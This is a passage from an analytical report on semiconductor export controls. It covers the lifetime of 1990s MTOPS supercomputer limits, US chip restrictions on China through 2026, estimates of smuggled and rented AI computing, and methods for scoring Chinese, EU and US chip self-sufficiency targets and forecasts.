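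The limit stopped being enforceable much earlier if the Stanford estimates are right. The fastest uncontrollable machine in mid-1995 had 4,200 MTOPS. At 35% annual growth, it would reach the 7,000 MTOPS limit in 1.7 years, in early 1997, about a year after the rules took effect. The limit therefore lasted one year if judged by the fastest uncontrollable machine, or eight if judged by desktops. The one-year figure matters more to a government trying to deny a capability, because a serious buyer would look for the fastest machine available rather than wait for desktops to catch up.

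Officials can also use this calculation to decide how often to review a limit. In 1995 the top of the sensible range was 1.7 times the bottom, which was the speed of the fastest uncontrollable machine. With that speed growing 35% a year, any fixed limit within the range would have fallen below the bottom in less than two years. Goodman and colleagues recommended a review at least every twelve months. The government left the civilian limit for Tier 3 unchanged for three and a half years, then announced five increases in two and a half years. To last three and a half years, a limit has to start at nearly three times the speed of the fastest uncontrollable machine. In 1995 that limit would have been about 12,000 MTOPS, high enough to release the computers needed for both groups of military uses.

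The later increases followed commercial products more closely than military needs. The 2002 limit of 190,000 MTOPS matched a popular type of server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors. In 2004 that limit was equivalent to between 16 and 32 desktops, while the civilian limit in 1998 was equivalent to 17 personal computers. The limit was therefore about as far ahead of the desktop as it had been six years earlier, or at most twice as far.

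In December 2005 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's successor, agreed to replace MTOPS with a measure called adjusted peak performance. It is measured in weighted teraflops, based on trillions of additions and multiplications a second using numbers of at least 64 bits. Critics had complained that MTOPS ignored memory and the connections between processors, both of which affect real speed. Some objected that a switch to teraflops would only replace one measure of speed with another and would not address how fast computers were changing.

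The lifetime formula works with either MTOPS or 64-bit speed, as long as the analyst uses the same unit throughout, because the two may grow at different rates. A limit based on 64-bit speed would miss most of what AI accelerators can do, because they work mainly on numbers of 16 bits or fewer.

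## Measuring the effect of chip controls on China since 2018

A government can hold back another country's AI computing by denying it finished chips, the tools to make them, the memory mounted beside them, or the use of chips in foreign data centers. Since 2018 the United States has restricted China's access to all four, roughly in that order. It also reversed its policy on finished chips twice, and by 2026 the Chinese government was blocking some of the same imports. These changes make it hard to isolate the effect of the American controls.

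### What each control denied

| Date | Step | What it denied or allowed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Ban on American sales to ZTE, lifted in July | American chips and software for one company |
| May 2019 | Licence requirement for sales to Huawei | American chips and software for one company |
| May and August 2020 | Extension to foreign factories using American tools | Chips that TSMC made for Huawei |
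| October 2022 | Controls on the whole country | AI accelerators and advanced chipmaking tools |
| October 2023 | Revised limits | Accelerators that Nvidia had redesigned to stay legal |
| December 2024 | Further controls | HBM and more chipmaking tools |
| April to July 2025 | Halt on Nvidia's H20, then reversal | A weaker accelerator made for China |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of licences | Allowed some sales of the stronger H200 |
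| November 2026 | Rule on remote access and five other countries | Rented computing power and indirect shipments |

ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. Less than a month after the ban, it announced that it had stopped its main business. Washington lifted the ban after ZTE agreed to pay a $1 billion fine. The ban got the United States a concession within months, but it also showed other Chinese companies how much they could lose by depending on American chips.

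Huawei was less exposed because it designed many of its own chips, which TSMC could still make after the 2019 listing. The 2020 rules barred this, and TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei that September. The Dutch government, under American pressure, had already let ASML's licence to send an EUV machine to China lapse in 2019.

The October 2022 rules covered advanced chips, computers containing them, some chipmaking equipment and certain work by Americans, according to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. A chip needed a licence only if it both calculated quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia therefore sold China the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as the banned chips but exchanged data more slowly. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the data-exchange test, which ended those sales.

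Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20. The American rules rate a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP, which is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it operates on. The H20's rating was 2,368, just under a limit of 2,400 and 15% of the H100's rating. However, it moved data to and from its memory faster than the H100. TPP doesn't count memory speed, and critics of MTOPS had complained about the same omission twenty years earlier.

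The Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later, as Becher reports in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if 25% of the proceeds went to the US government, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The H200 computes as fast as the H100 and nearly seven times as fast as the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Conditions in the Federal Register capped shipments to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States.

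### The rule on remote access

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could rent restricted chips in a foreign data center without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), filed on 16 November and in force three days later, requires suppliers to get a licence to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) described the rule as covering only data centers located in embargoed countries, which would not have affected most of the rental business.

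The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s or, based on 8-bit speed, about 86 of Nvidia's Rubin accelerators, slightly more than one standard rack. Linked data centers count together, so a customer can't stay under the limit by spreading its work among several of them. The supercomputer thresholds of the 1990s had no such protection against buyers who combined machines. The new limit is still a fixed number, so it will take fewer chips to reach it with each generation.

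The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users. The exemption could become a large loophole, because the same chips can train AI models and it is hard for outsiders to check what a customer runs on them.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies that meet reporting requirements. It formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 plan for worldwide licensing that the government never enforced. China's foreign ministry called the new rule "typical economic coercion" and promised a response, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion": Chinese foreign ministry* (2026).

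Companies reacted within days. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, cites reports that Nvidia told the makers of its AI servers to stop deliveries to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and that banks froze loans to affected projects. The firm has tracked $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Some of that business may return, since data centers that already serve Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

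### Counting by units, computing power and use

Nvidia says it once held about 95% of China's market for AI accelerators. *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (TechNode, 2026) reports an estimate by the market research company IDC that Nvidia's share was 34% of units in the first half of 2026. Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators, down 44% from a year earlier. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000, for a 28% share. Four other Chinese suppliers (Alibaba's T-Head, Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Hygon) together had 19%.

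These shares count slow and fast chips equally, although their speeds differ widely. IDC also did not say which products make up Nvidia's 34%, or whether they include its newer Blackwell chips, according to *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). The table assumes that each Huawei chip is half as fast as an H100, which is Epoch AI's figure for Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950.

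| If all of Nvidia's chips were | Speed relative to an H100 | Computing power, in H100-equivalents | Nvidia's share of the two companies' total |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 0.15 | 102,000 | 26% |
| H200 | 1 | 678,000 | 70% |
| B300, a Blackwell chip | about 2.3 | about 1.6 million | about 85% |

By units, Nvidia's share of the two companies' total is 54%, but the same shipments could mean that Huawei supplied most of the new computing power or very little of it. The first licensed H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent only in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. That was after the period IDC counted, so legal H200 sales probably make up little of the 678,000.

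Unit counts can also change suddenly. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that the rules allow Nvidia to sell. IDC counted about 2 million units in the whole market for the half-year, so including those cards as AI accelerators could make Nvidia dominant again. Forkast estimates Nvidia's share at only 8%. A market share is of little use unless the analyst knows which products it covers.

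Speed ratings also depend on the number format. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction as Nvidia struggles* cites a February 2026 study by the bank MUFG that puts Huawei's older Ascend 910C close to the H100 in computing power. Epoch AI puts the newer Ascend 950 at half an H100. The two claims may use different formats. H100-equivalents usually compare 8-bit speeds, and a chip that does well on 16-bit numbers may gain less from switching to 8-bit ones.

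Chinese chips compete fairly well at inference, the running of finished models, but much less well at training, according to Tom's Hardware. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reached the same conclusion in July. A company can split inference among many separate chips, whereas training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly and depends more on mature software. Chinese chips can therefore have a share above 50% while China still depends heavily on Nvidia for the most demanding work.

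### Limits on Chinese production

Worldwide, Huawei is much further behind. Epoch AI expects its 2026 output to be less than 4% of Nvidia's, measured by computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* gets a similar result from what it considers very aggressive assumptions about Huawei's production:

| Year | Assumed Huawei output | Share of Nvidia's computing power |
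|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 800,000 chips | 5% |
| 2026 | 2 million chips | 4% |
| 2027 | 4 million chips | 2% |

Huawei's share falls even as its output doubles each year, because Nvidia makes more chips and each one is faster. IDC's figures suggest that the assumption for 2026 was generous. At its first-half rate, Huawei would ship about 1.1 million accelerators that year.

The Council on Foreign Relations attributes Huawei's trouble largely to the controls on tools. SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, is stuck at 7 nanometres without EUV machines, while TSMC makes Rubin on a 3-nanometre process. A chip on an older node has fewer transistors and uses more power for the same work. Yield also affects the cost of each chip. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2025 that about 40% of Huawei's AI chips worked, up from 20% a year earlier, which would halve the processing cost of each working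 chip. The learning curve predicts an improvement of that size for a newcomer gaining experience.

Epoch AI considers HBM a tighter limit than processors and expects China's growing memory production to be too small for Huawei to catch up with Nvidia by 2030. The December 2024 control on HBM may therefore matter more than the better-known bans on Nvidia's chips. However, it came late enough for Chinese companies to stockpile foreign HBM first. Factories can use these stockpiles to raise output for a while, even though nobody in China can replace the memory they use.

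Huawei's shipments also overstate what Chinese factories can make. In 2024 the research company TechInsights found a TSMC-made processor in a Huawei accelerator, four years after TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei directly. The Bureau of Industry and Security responded with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, and the November 2026 rule tightened the checks on foundries again.

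Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype lithography machine that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. ASML took nine years to get from a prototype to chips on sale. A Chinese team could move faster because it knows the method works, but a prototype alone is weak evidence of when a factory could use the machine.

### Smuggled and rented computing

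Smuggled chips add to the computing power China gets from domestic production and legal imports. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total, which implies a total of roughly 2 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the supply at 2.7 million, but this includes an estimate of the Western cloud computing that Chinese companies used. A second ChinaTalk article adds up the computing work those companies needed to do and reaches 2.8 million. Its author acknowledges a good deal of guesswork and warns that errors in both counts could happen to cancel out.

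China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI. Such gaps can have innocent causes, since countries may record either where a product was made or where a ship last loaded it. The customs category also includes ordinary servers. The price of the servers is better evidence than the gap alone. Nanos and colleagues argue that many of the machines must contain AI chips because those shipped through Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server.

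Nanos and colleagues also estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. In January 2026, the world's AI chips had the combined computing power of more than 15 million H100s and needed over 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. At that ratio, 1.5 gigawatts is around 2.2 million H100-equivalents, above the top of Epoch AI's range. The conversion is crude because newer chips do more work per watt and the SemiAnalysis figure covers most of another year, but the two estimates are still too far apart to treat either as a measurement. There is now little doubt that smuggling occurs. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged it before the Senate in December 2026, according to Euronews' *Are Nvidia's AI chips reaching China despite US export bans, and how?* (2026).

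### Why Nvidia's share fell

Nvidia could have lost sales in China because Washington restricted exports of its chips, because Beijing discouraged companies from buying them, or because Chinese chips improved. China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China's AI Chip Market, Nvidia's Share Falls* (2026) mentions all three causes but doesn't estimate how much each contributed to the decline. Data on both prices and quantities can help separate them.

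By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) in mainland China, about three times its price a year earlier. Fewer Nvidia sales at a much higher price suggest that someone was restricting supply. If buyers had left Nvidia because they preferred Chinese chips, the price would have fallen. Part of the rise may reflect worldwide memory shortages, so a better test would compare Chinese prices with prices for the same server elsewhere.

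Nvidia's first-half shipments fell by about 530,000 chips from 2025 to 2026, while Huawei's rose by less than 272,000. Even if every additional Huawei chip replaced one of Nvidia's, that would account for only about half of the fall. Other Chinese suppliers may have replaced some of the rest, but buyers who cannot get an Nvidia chip may also take a Chinese one without preferring it.

Both the US and Chinese governments have restricted chip supply, so an analyst has to check which one was responsible for each product. The United States has never allowed the sale of Nvidia's best Blackwell chips to China, which is why they are absent from legal imports. It had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies by May 2026, but in November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports. Chinese officials had reportedly told companies that they could buy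 limited numbers of H200s for training but should use Chinese processors first for inference.

Those 600,000 chips exceed the fall in Nvidia's half-year shipments. If they had all entered China in the first half of 2026 without displacing any other chips, Nvidia's share would have been 49% instead of 34%. This calculation is too simple, since some of the chips probably arrived in Hong Kong later, but it shows that Beijing's choices could matter as much as Washington's.

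The American controls probably influenced those choices too. After the sudden halt of H20 sales in 2025, Chinese officials had good reason to doubt that any American chip would remain available. Attributing every chip Beijing refused to Chinese policy alone will therefore understate the controls' effect.

On 17 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping licensed H200s and related chips to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter and gave no reason for stopping. That revenue cannot account for the whole Hong Kong stockpile of 600,000 chips, because it would come to only $4,000 per chip, far too little for an H200.

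### Effects on companies

The best evidence on American companies covers export controls in general. In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, a 2024 paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani, Han and colleagues used records of supplier relationships to find American firms whose Chinese customers had come under controls, then compared them with other firms before and after each announcement. Together, the affected suppliers lost about $130 billion in market value, and their profits, employment and bank borrowing fell. They were more likely to drop Chinese customers, including some that the controls did not target, but the researchers found no sign that they replaced those customers with others in the United States or friendly countries.

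The comparison could mislead if the government targeted the customers of firms that already had worse prospects. The market losses also reflect investors' expectations in the first weeks, which can be wrong. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion after the H20 halt, yet its share price reached a record in October 2026. A company that loses China loses much less than its former Chinese sales if customers elsewhere will buy every chip it can make.

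The evidence on Chinese companies is weaker. *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (Han, Jiang and Mei, 2024) used patents to measure how far the two countries' technologies had separated. In fields that separated more, Chinese firms produced more patents but had lower productivity and market value. These findings are correlations, and most of the data predate the chip controls, but they are a reason not to treat patent counts as proof that a control has strengthened an industry.

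The export control that cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020 seriously damaged the company but did not destroy it. Huawei's revenue fell 29% in 2021, though it had also sold its Honor phone business. In August 2023 it released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC. TSMC had been making 5-nanometre processors for Huawei in 2020, so after three years Huawei was still one generation behind the node it had lost. By 2024 its revenue was close to its earlier peak.

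### Years lost or an industry gained

Supporters of the controls often point to how far behind Chinese chips are. Epoch AI expects Huawei to trail Nvidia by three to four years until at least 2030. As with the Soviet Union, however, a lag is different from the delay a control causes. To estimate the delay, let C be the computing power China would have had without controls, A what it has, and g the factor by which its computing power grows each year. The delay in years is

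ln(C / A) / ln(g)

Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that A was about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, when the world had about 15 million.

| Computing power without controls | Delay if China's grows 2.5-fold a year | If it grows 1.5-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 0.4 years | 1 year |
| 5 million, a third of the world's total | 1 year | 2.3 years |
| 15 million, the world's entire total | 2.2 years | 5 years |

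If computing power grows as fast as worldwide chip sales have since 2024, the controls would have set China back just over two years even in the absurd case where it would otherwise have owned every AI chip in the world. A delay of about a year is more plausible. That could still matter a great deal in a field that moves this fast, but claims that the controls have already set China back many years in computing power require either a much slower growth rate or a different measure.

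The gap between individual chips is better evidence that the controls on tools have worked. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* puts Huawei's Ascend 910B of 2022 at a third of the H100's performance and a third of its price. Epoch AI now expects Nvidia's best chip in 2027 to be about 17.5 times as powerful as Huawei's, at least on paper. Nvidia has also had far more money from AI customers to spend on new designs, so the controls may not explain all of the widening.

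Baums argues, by contrast, that the controls helped Chinese suppliers by sending them customers. Consistent with this, nine of the eleven Chinese chipmakers that IDC tracks shipped more in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. But AI chip sales have grown quickly almost everywhere, and China was subsidising its chip industry long before 2022. Rising sales alone therefore don't show how much of the growth would have happened without the controls.

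Both sides could be right for a while, because controls can reduce China's computing power now and also make its chip industry grow faster. Suppose controls cut China's computing power to 40% of what it would have been, then raise the growth rate of that computing power from 2.5-fold to 3-fold a year. After five years, China would have as much computing power as it would have had without controls. If growth rose only to 2.6-fold, this would take about 23 years.

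Chinese HBM production is one test of the larger boost, since a rapid rise in volume and quality after 2024 would remove the limit that Epoch AI considers most important. Another test is what Chinese companies buy when both governments let them choose. If Beijing admitted the H200s waiting in Hong Kong and Huawei kept its customers at similar prices, that would be good evidence that China's chip industry can compete without protection. Beijing's reluctance to admit them suggests that its officials doubt Huawei would keep those customers.

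## Scoring self-sufficiency targets and market-share forecasts

Governments that fear losing access to foreign chips often set a target for their self-sufficiency rate, which is domestic chip production divided by domestic consumption. These targets are hard to check because published rates vary widely. The rates for China include 41.4% for 2022, and both about 33% and about 14% for 2024. Most of the differences come from what each source counts.

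### What a self-sufficiency rate counts

One choice in scoring a self-sufficiency target is whether to count chips or their value. Suppose a country uses 90 simple chips at $1 each and 10 advanced chips at $100 each, and makes 60 of the simple ones itself. It supplies 60% of its chips but only 5.5% of their value. *Where has China's push for chip self-reliance taken it?* (Li, 2026) reports that the number of chips China produced rose 85% between 2020 and 2025. Estimates by TechInsights imply that their value rose only 39%.

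The self-sufficiency rate also depends heavily on whether it includes chips that foreign companies make in China. IC Insights' *China Forecast to Fall Far Short of its "Made in China 2025" Goals for ICs* (2021) puts the value of chips made in China in 2020 at $22.7 billion, or 15.9% of the Chinese market. Foreign companies such as SK Hynix, Samsung and TSMC made most of them. Companies headquartered in China made $8.3 billion worth, or about 6% of the market.

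The 41.4% figure comes from Wei Shaojun, a Tsinghua University professor and senior official of the China Semiconductor Industry Association. Tom's Hardware's *Goals of 'Made in China 2025' Are Unachievable* describes it as the share of domestically produced chips by value, but factories in China made far too few chips to reach that share. The figure fits Chinese chip designers' sales as a share of the Chinese market much better. *Taiwan and the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2023), from the Taipei Representative Office in Singapore, puts those sales at $74.5 billion in 2022 and the market at $180.4 billion, a ratio of 41.3%. If Wei used this method, a chip that a Shanghai company designed and TSMC made in Taiwan counts as Chinese, although an embargo could stop its production.

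The design figure is uncertain. *China's chip design industry grows 16.5% in 2022 despite US bans* (Ma, 2022) converts almost the same amount of yuan into $78.7 billion, which would raise the rate to 44%. Digitimes estimates the design industry's revenue at $31.5 billion, which would lower the rate to 17%. Wei also said that Chinese-owned plants could process 440,000 wafers a month, 29% of the roughly 1.5 million the country needed.

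Adding up sales from every stage of production gives an even higher rate. China's design, manufacturing and packaging businesses had combined sales of 1.2 trillion yuan in 2022, or about $180 billion. Buyers in China spent the same amount on chips, so this method would put the country's self-sufficiency at 100%. But the total double-counts some revenue, because a designer's price already covers what it paid the factory.

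The 33% figure has a looser definition. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Targets 80% Chip Self-Sufficiency by 2030* (2026), citing the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, defines it as the share of domestic supply that Chinese companies provide. That seems to exclude foreign-owned plants, but it doesn't specify whether the share is by value or whether chips made abroad for Chinese designers count. The 14% figure is Goldman Sachs's estimate of the share of demand, by value, that domestic suppliers met.

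| Rate | Year | What counts as Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| about 100% | 2022 | Sales of design, manufacturing and packaging businesses added together |
| 41.4% | 2022 | Probably sales of Chinese designers, wherever the chips were made |
| about 33% | 2024 | Supply from Chinese companies |
| 18.4% | 2025 | Chips made in China, including in foreign-owned plants, by value |
| about 14% | 2024 | Supply from domestic companies, by value |
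| 6.9% | 2021 | Chips made in China by Chinese-owned companies, by value |

Consumption also has more than one definition. Factories in China put many of the chips they buy into phones and computers for export. China's planners put the country's share of the world chip market at 53.7% in 2016. *The Potential Impacts of the Made in China 2025 Roadmap* (Kim and VerWey 2019) estimates that the share would be about 20% without the chips in exported goods. Using the smaller market as the denominator would multiply any self-sufficiency rate by about 2.7.

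Even with a fixed definition, the rate can rise without any growth in production. Taipei Representative Office in Singapore (2025) reprints TechInsights figures that put production in China at $31.2 billion in 2021 and $31.4 billion in 2023. The rate rose from 17.6% to 23.3% because the Chinese market shrank from $177 billion to $135 billion. The market then recovered. In the *McClean Report November 2025* (2025), TechInsights expected production of $33.6 billion in a $183 billion market for 2025, which would put the rate back down at 18.4%.

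### A scorecard of government targets

China's best-known chip target comes from Made in China 2025, a plan for ten industries that the State Council published in May 2015. Most analysts describe the target as 40% self-sufficiency in chips by 2020 and 70% by 2025. But a staff study for a US congressional commission, *Made in China 2025* (Blaugher, Gordon and Dagher-Margosian, 2025), points out that the 70% applied to "core basic components and key basic materials" across the whole economy.

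An advisory committee under the State Council published separate figures for chips that autumn. CSET's *Roadmap of Major Technical Domains for Made in China 2025* (2020), a translation by a Georgetown University research center, shows domestic output meeting 49% of demand in 2020 and 75% in 2030. The roadmap has no figure for 2025, but steady growth between those dates would give about 61%. These were projections, though most analysts treat them as goals. A 2017 revision raised the 2020 figure to 58% and the 2030 figure to 80%.

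The roadmap also started from a high base, putting China's self-sufficiency at 41% in 2015, whereas the TechInsights figures give 16%. Kim and VerWey show that the revised version counted foreign-owned plants as Chinese and assumed that China exported none of the chips it made. They think its production figures came from the China Semiconductor Industry Association, whose totals add the different stages together. The 49% goal and TechInsights' 16.6% for 2020 are therefore based on different measures. China probably missed the goal on both, since even Wei's generous figure was 41.4% two years after the deadline.

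In 2013 the European Commission aimed for about 20% of world chip production by 2020. Europe's share stayed near 10%, and in 2021 the Commission set a 20% target for 2030. The European Court of Auditors warned in April 2025 that the Commission's forecast for 2030 was 11.7%, up from 9.8% in 2022. To reach 20%, Europe's output would have to grow about 9% a year faster than the world's, but the forecast implies about 2%.

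The American goal is narrower and covers only leading-edge logic chips. In February 2024 Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said the United States should make about 20% of the world's supply of these chips by 2030, up from almost none. The United States had about 10% of world capacity for chips of all kinds, according to Tom's Hardware.

| Target | Set | Deadline | Outcome or latest figure |
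|---|---|---|---|
| China: 40% of its chip demand | 2015 | 2020 | Missed, 16.6% made in China |
| China: 49% in the roadmap, later 58% | 2015 and 2017 | 2020 | Missed, though the measures differ |
| China: 70% of its chip demand | 2015 | 2025 | Missed, 18.4% made in China |
| China: 50% of its chipmaking equipment | 2015 | 2020 | Missed, 16% in late 2024 |
| China: 30% of its chipmaking equipment | by 2025 | 2025 | Reportedly met, 35% |
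| EU: 20% of world chip production | 2013 | 2020 | Missed, about 10% |
| EU: 20% of world chip production by value | 2021 | 2030 | Forecast of 11.7% |
| US: 20% of leading-edge logic chips | 2024 | 2030 | Still open |
| China: 80% of its chip demand | 2017, and by industry executives in 2026 | 2030 | Still open, about 33% in 2024 |

China appears to have passed its 30% target for domestic equipment in 2025, but the figures differ widely. Trade press reports put the domestic share at 35%, while Blaugher and colleagues give 16% for the third quarter of 2024. It would be remarkable for the share to more than double in a little over a year, so the two figures may cover different machines. The 30% target was also much easier than the 50% target that China had missed. The long-term rise is better supported. Li cites estimates by the brokerage China Securities that the domestic share rose from 4.9%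 in 2018 to 19.9% in 2023.

A simple hit or miss hides how far a country got. A more informative score is the share of the planned gain that it achieved:

(outcome − starting rate) / (target − starting rate)

For chips made in China, the rate rose from 15.9% in 2015 to 18.4% in 2025. China gained 2.5 of the 54.1 percentage points it needed to reach 70%, a score of about 5%. On Wei's figures, the rate rose from 13% in 2013 to 41.4% in 2022, half of the way to 70% with three years left. An official could cite Wei's figures to call the plan a partial success, while a critic could cite the others to call it a near-total failure. As with the choice of past cases, an analyst should choose the measure in advance, and take the starting and ending rates from the same series.

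City governments in China have already set targets that are open to the same dispute. TrendForce's *China Accelerates AI Chip Independence Drive, Reportedly Aiming 70% Self-Sufficiency by 2027* reports that Shanghai wants 70% of its data-center chips to be domestically designed or produced. Under that wording, chips designed in China but made in a foreign factory could count.

### How independent forecasts did

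Independent analysts had less reason than governments to be optimistic, and some were much more accurate. The table compares three of their forecasts with the two government targets, all measured as production in China as a share of the Chinese market.

| Forecast or target | Year it was for | Predicted rate | Outcome | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese government | 2020 | 40% | 16.6% | 23 too high |
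| Digitimes Research | 2020 | 40% | 16.6% | 23 too high |
| IC Insights, 2019 | 2023 | 20.5% | 23.3% | 3 too low |
| Chinese government | 2025 | 70% | 18.4% | 52 too high |
| IC Insights, January 2021 | 2025 | 19.4% | 18.4% | 1 too high |

Independent forecasts could also be inaccurate. Chai reported in *China IC self-sufficiency rate to reach 40% by 2020* that Digitimes Research expected China to meet and possibly exceed the government's target. The forecast relied on large factories that foundries in China planned to open by the end of 2018. Planned capacity is a poor guide to the self-sufficiency rate because plants open late, run below capacity or make cheap chips.

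IC Insights did far better on the rate, but partly by luck. Its 2019 forecast, reported by eeNews Europe, put 2023 production in China at $47.0 billion, which was 50% too high. It also implied a Chinese market of about $229 billion, 70% above the TechInsights figure. Because the rate is production divided by market size, the two errors largely cancelled out. The 2021 forecast had smaller errors that also offset each other, with production 29% too high and the market 22%. These forecasts would have badly misled anyone who used them to plan a factory, even though the rate was nearly right.

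A forecast should also be more accurate than a simple rule. IC Insights reported that the rate rose from 10.2% in 2010 to 15.9% in 2020, a gain of just under 0.6 points a year. Extending that trend to 2025 gives 18.8%, slightly closer to the outcome than the company's forecast. Two forecasts are too few to judge IC Insights' skill. The outcomes come from TechInsights, which now publishes the McClean Report that IC Insights used to produce. Using one publication keeps the measure consistent, but it also means scoring the forecasts with figures from the forecaster's successor.

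Some forecasts cannot be scored because nobody stated the measure. In 2018 the industry association SEMI expected China to have 20% of global chip manufacturing in 2020. China made 5.7% of the world's chips by value in 2020, and had 18% of wafer capacity in 2022, including foreign-owned plants. SEMI's forecast was therefore more than three times too high if it meant value, but only slightly too high if it meant capacity.

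Analysts seem to have overestimated the value of China's chip output, but they may have underestimated how much mature-chip capacity it would build. TrendForce's *China's Share in Mature Process Capacity Predicted to Hit 29% in 2023* (2023) predicted that China's share of this capacity would rise from 29% in 2023 to 33% by 2027. SEMI's China president now expects it to rise from 25% in 2024 to 42% by 2028. The starting levels differ, so the two forecasts probably cover different sets of factories, but SEMI's implies a gain of about 4 points a year, compared with 1 in TrendForce's.

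Most forecasts of American chip capacity have not reached their deadlines. In 2020 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents American chip companies, and the consultancy BCG put the US share of world capacity at 12% and expected it to fall to 10% by 2030 without new subsidies. Their 2024 report put the share at 10% in 2022, so the fall they expected over ten years took about two, though rounding and changes in method could explain part of it. The first forecast was too optimistic about American capacity, even though SIA was lobbying for subsidies and had a reason to predict a steep decline.

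The 2024 report forecasts that, with subsidies in place, the US share will reach 14% by 2032, and 28% for logic chips below 10 nanometres. The 28% does not show that the government will meet its 20% goal for leading-edge chips, because it includes 7-nanometre plants, which are already behind the leading edge. Anyone scoring the goal in 2030 will have to decide which nodes are leading-edge then.

### Testing the 80% goal for 2030

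Thirteen executives from Chinese chip companies proposed the latest 80% goal in 2026. Chinascope's *China Targets Raising Semiconductor Self-Sufficiency to 80 Percent* lists NAURA, YMTC and SMIC among the companies involved. An analyst can test the goal long before 2030 by comparing the output growth it would require with past growth.

Let r0 be the starting rate, r1 the target, n the number of years and d the yearly growth in demand. Output equals the rate multiplied by demand, so its yearly growth has to be

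(r1 / r0)^(1/n) × (1 + d) − 1

TechInsights expects Chinese demand to grow 8% a year from 2025 to 2030. Raising the self-sufficiency rate from 33% in 2024 to 80% in 2030 means multiplying it by 2.42 over six years, or by 1.159 a year. With that demand growth, output would have to grow about 25% a year (1.159 × 1.08 ≈ 1.25), reaching nearly four times its 2024 level by 2030.

| Output | Period | Growth per year |
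|---|---|---|
| Needed for the 80% goal, starting from 33% | 2024–2030 | 25% |
| All chips made in China | 2010–2025 | 12% |
| All chips made in China, fastest six years between 2010 and 2023 | 2012–2018 | 18% |
| All chips made in China | 2021–2025 | 2% |
| Chinese-owned chipmakers, according to Wei | from 2016 | 14.7% |
| Foreign-owned chipmakers in China, according to Wei | from 2016 | 30% |

Only the foreign-owned plants grew faster than the goal requires, and the 33% figure appears to exclude them. If Chinese companies kept growing at the 14.7% that Wei reported, their share of demand would rise substantially, to about 47% in 2030, but would still clearly miss the goal.

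The result depends heavily on the starting rate. From Goldman Sachs's starting rate of 14%, output would have to grow 44% a year to reach 80%. Goldman Sachs expects the rate to reach about 37% by 2030. If demand grows 8% a year, output would have to grow 27% a year to meet that forecast, slightly more than the executives' goal requires from a starting rate of 33%. A target of 80% and a forecast of 37% can therefore imply nearly the same growth in China's chip output. Growth that fast would be unusual by past standards, but at least one outside forecaster expects it.

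### Large gains behind a missed target

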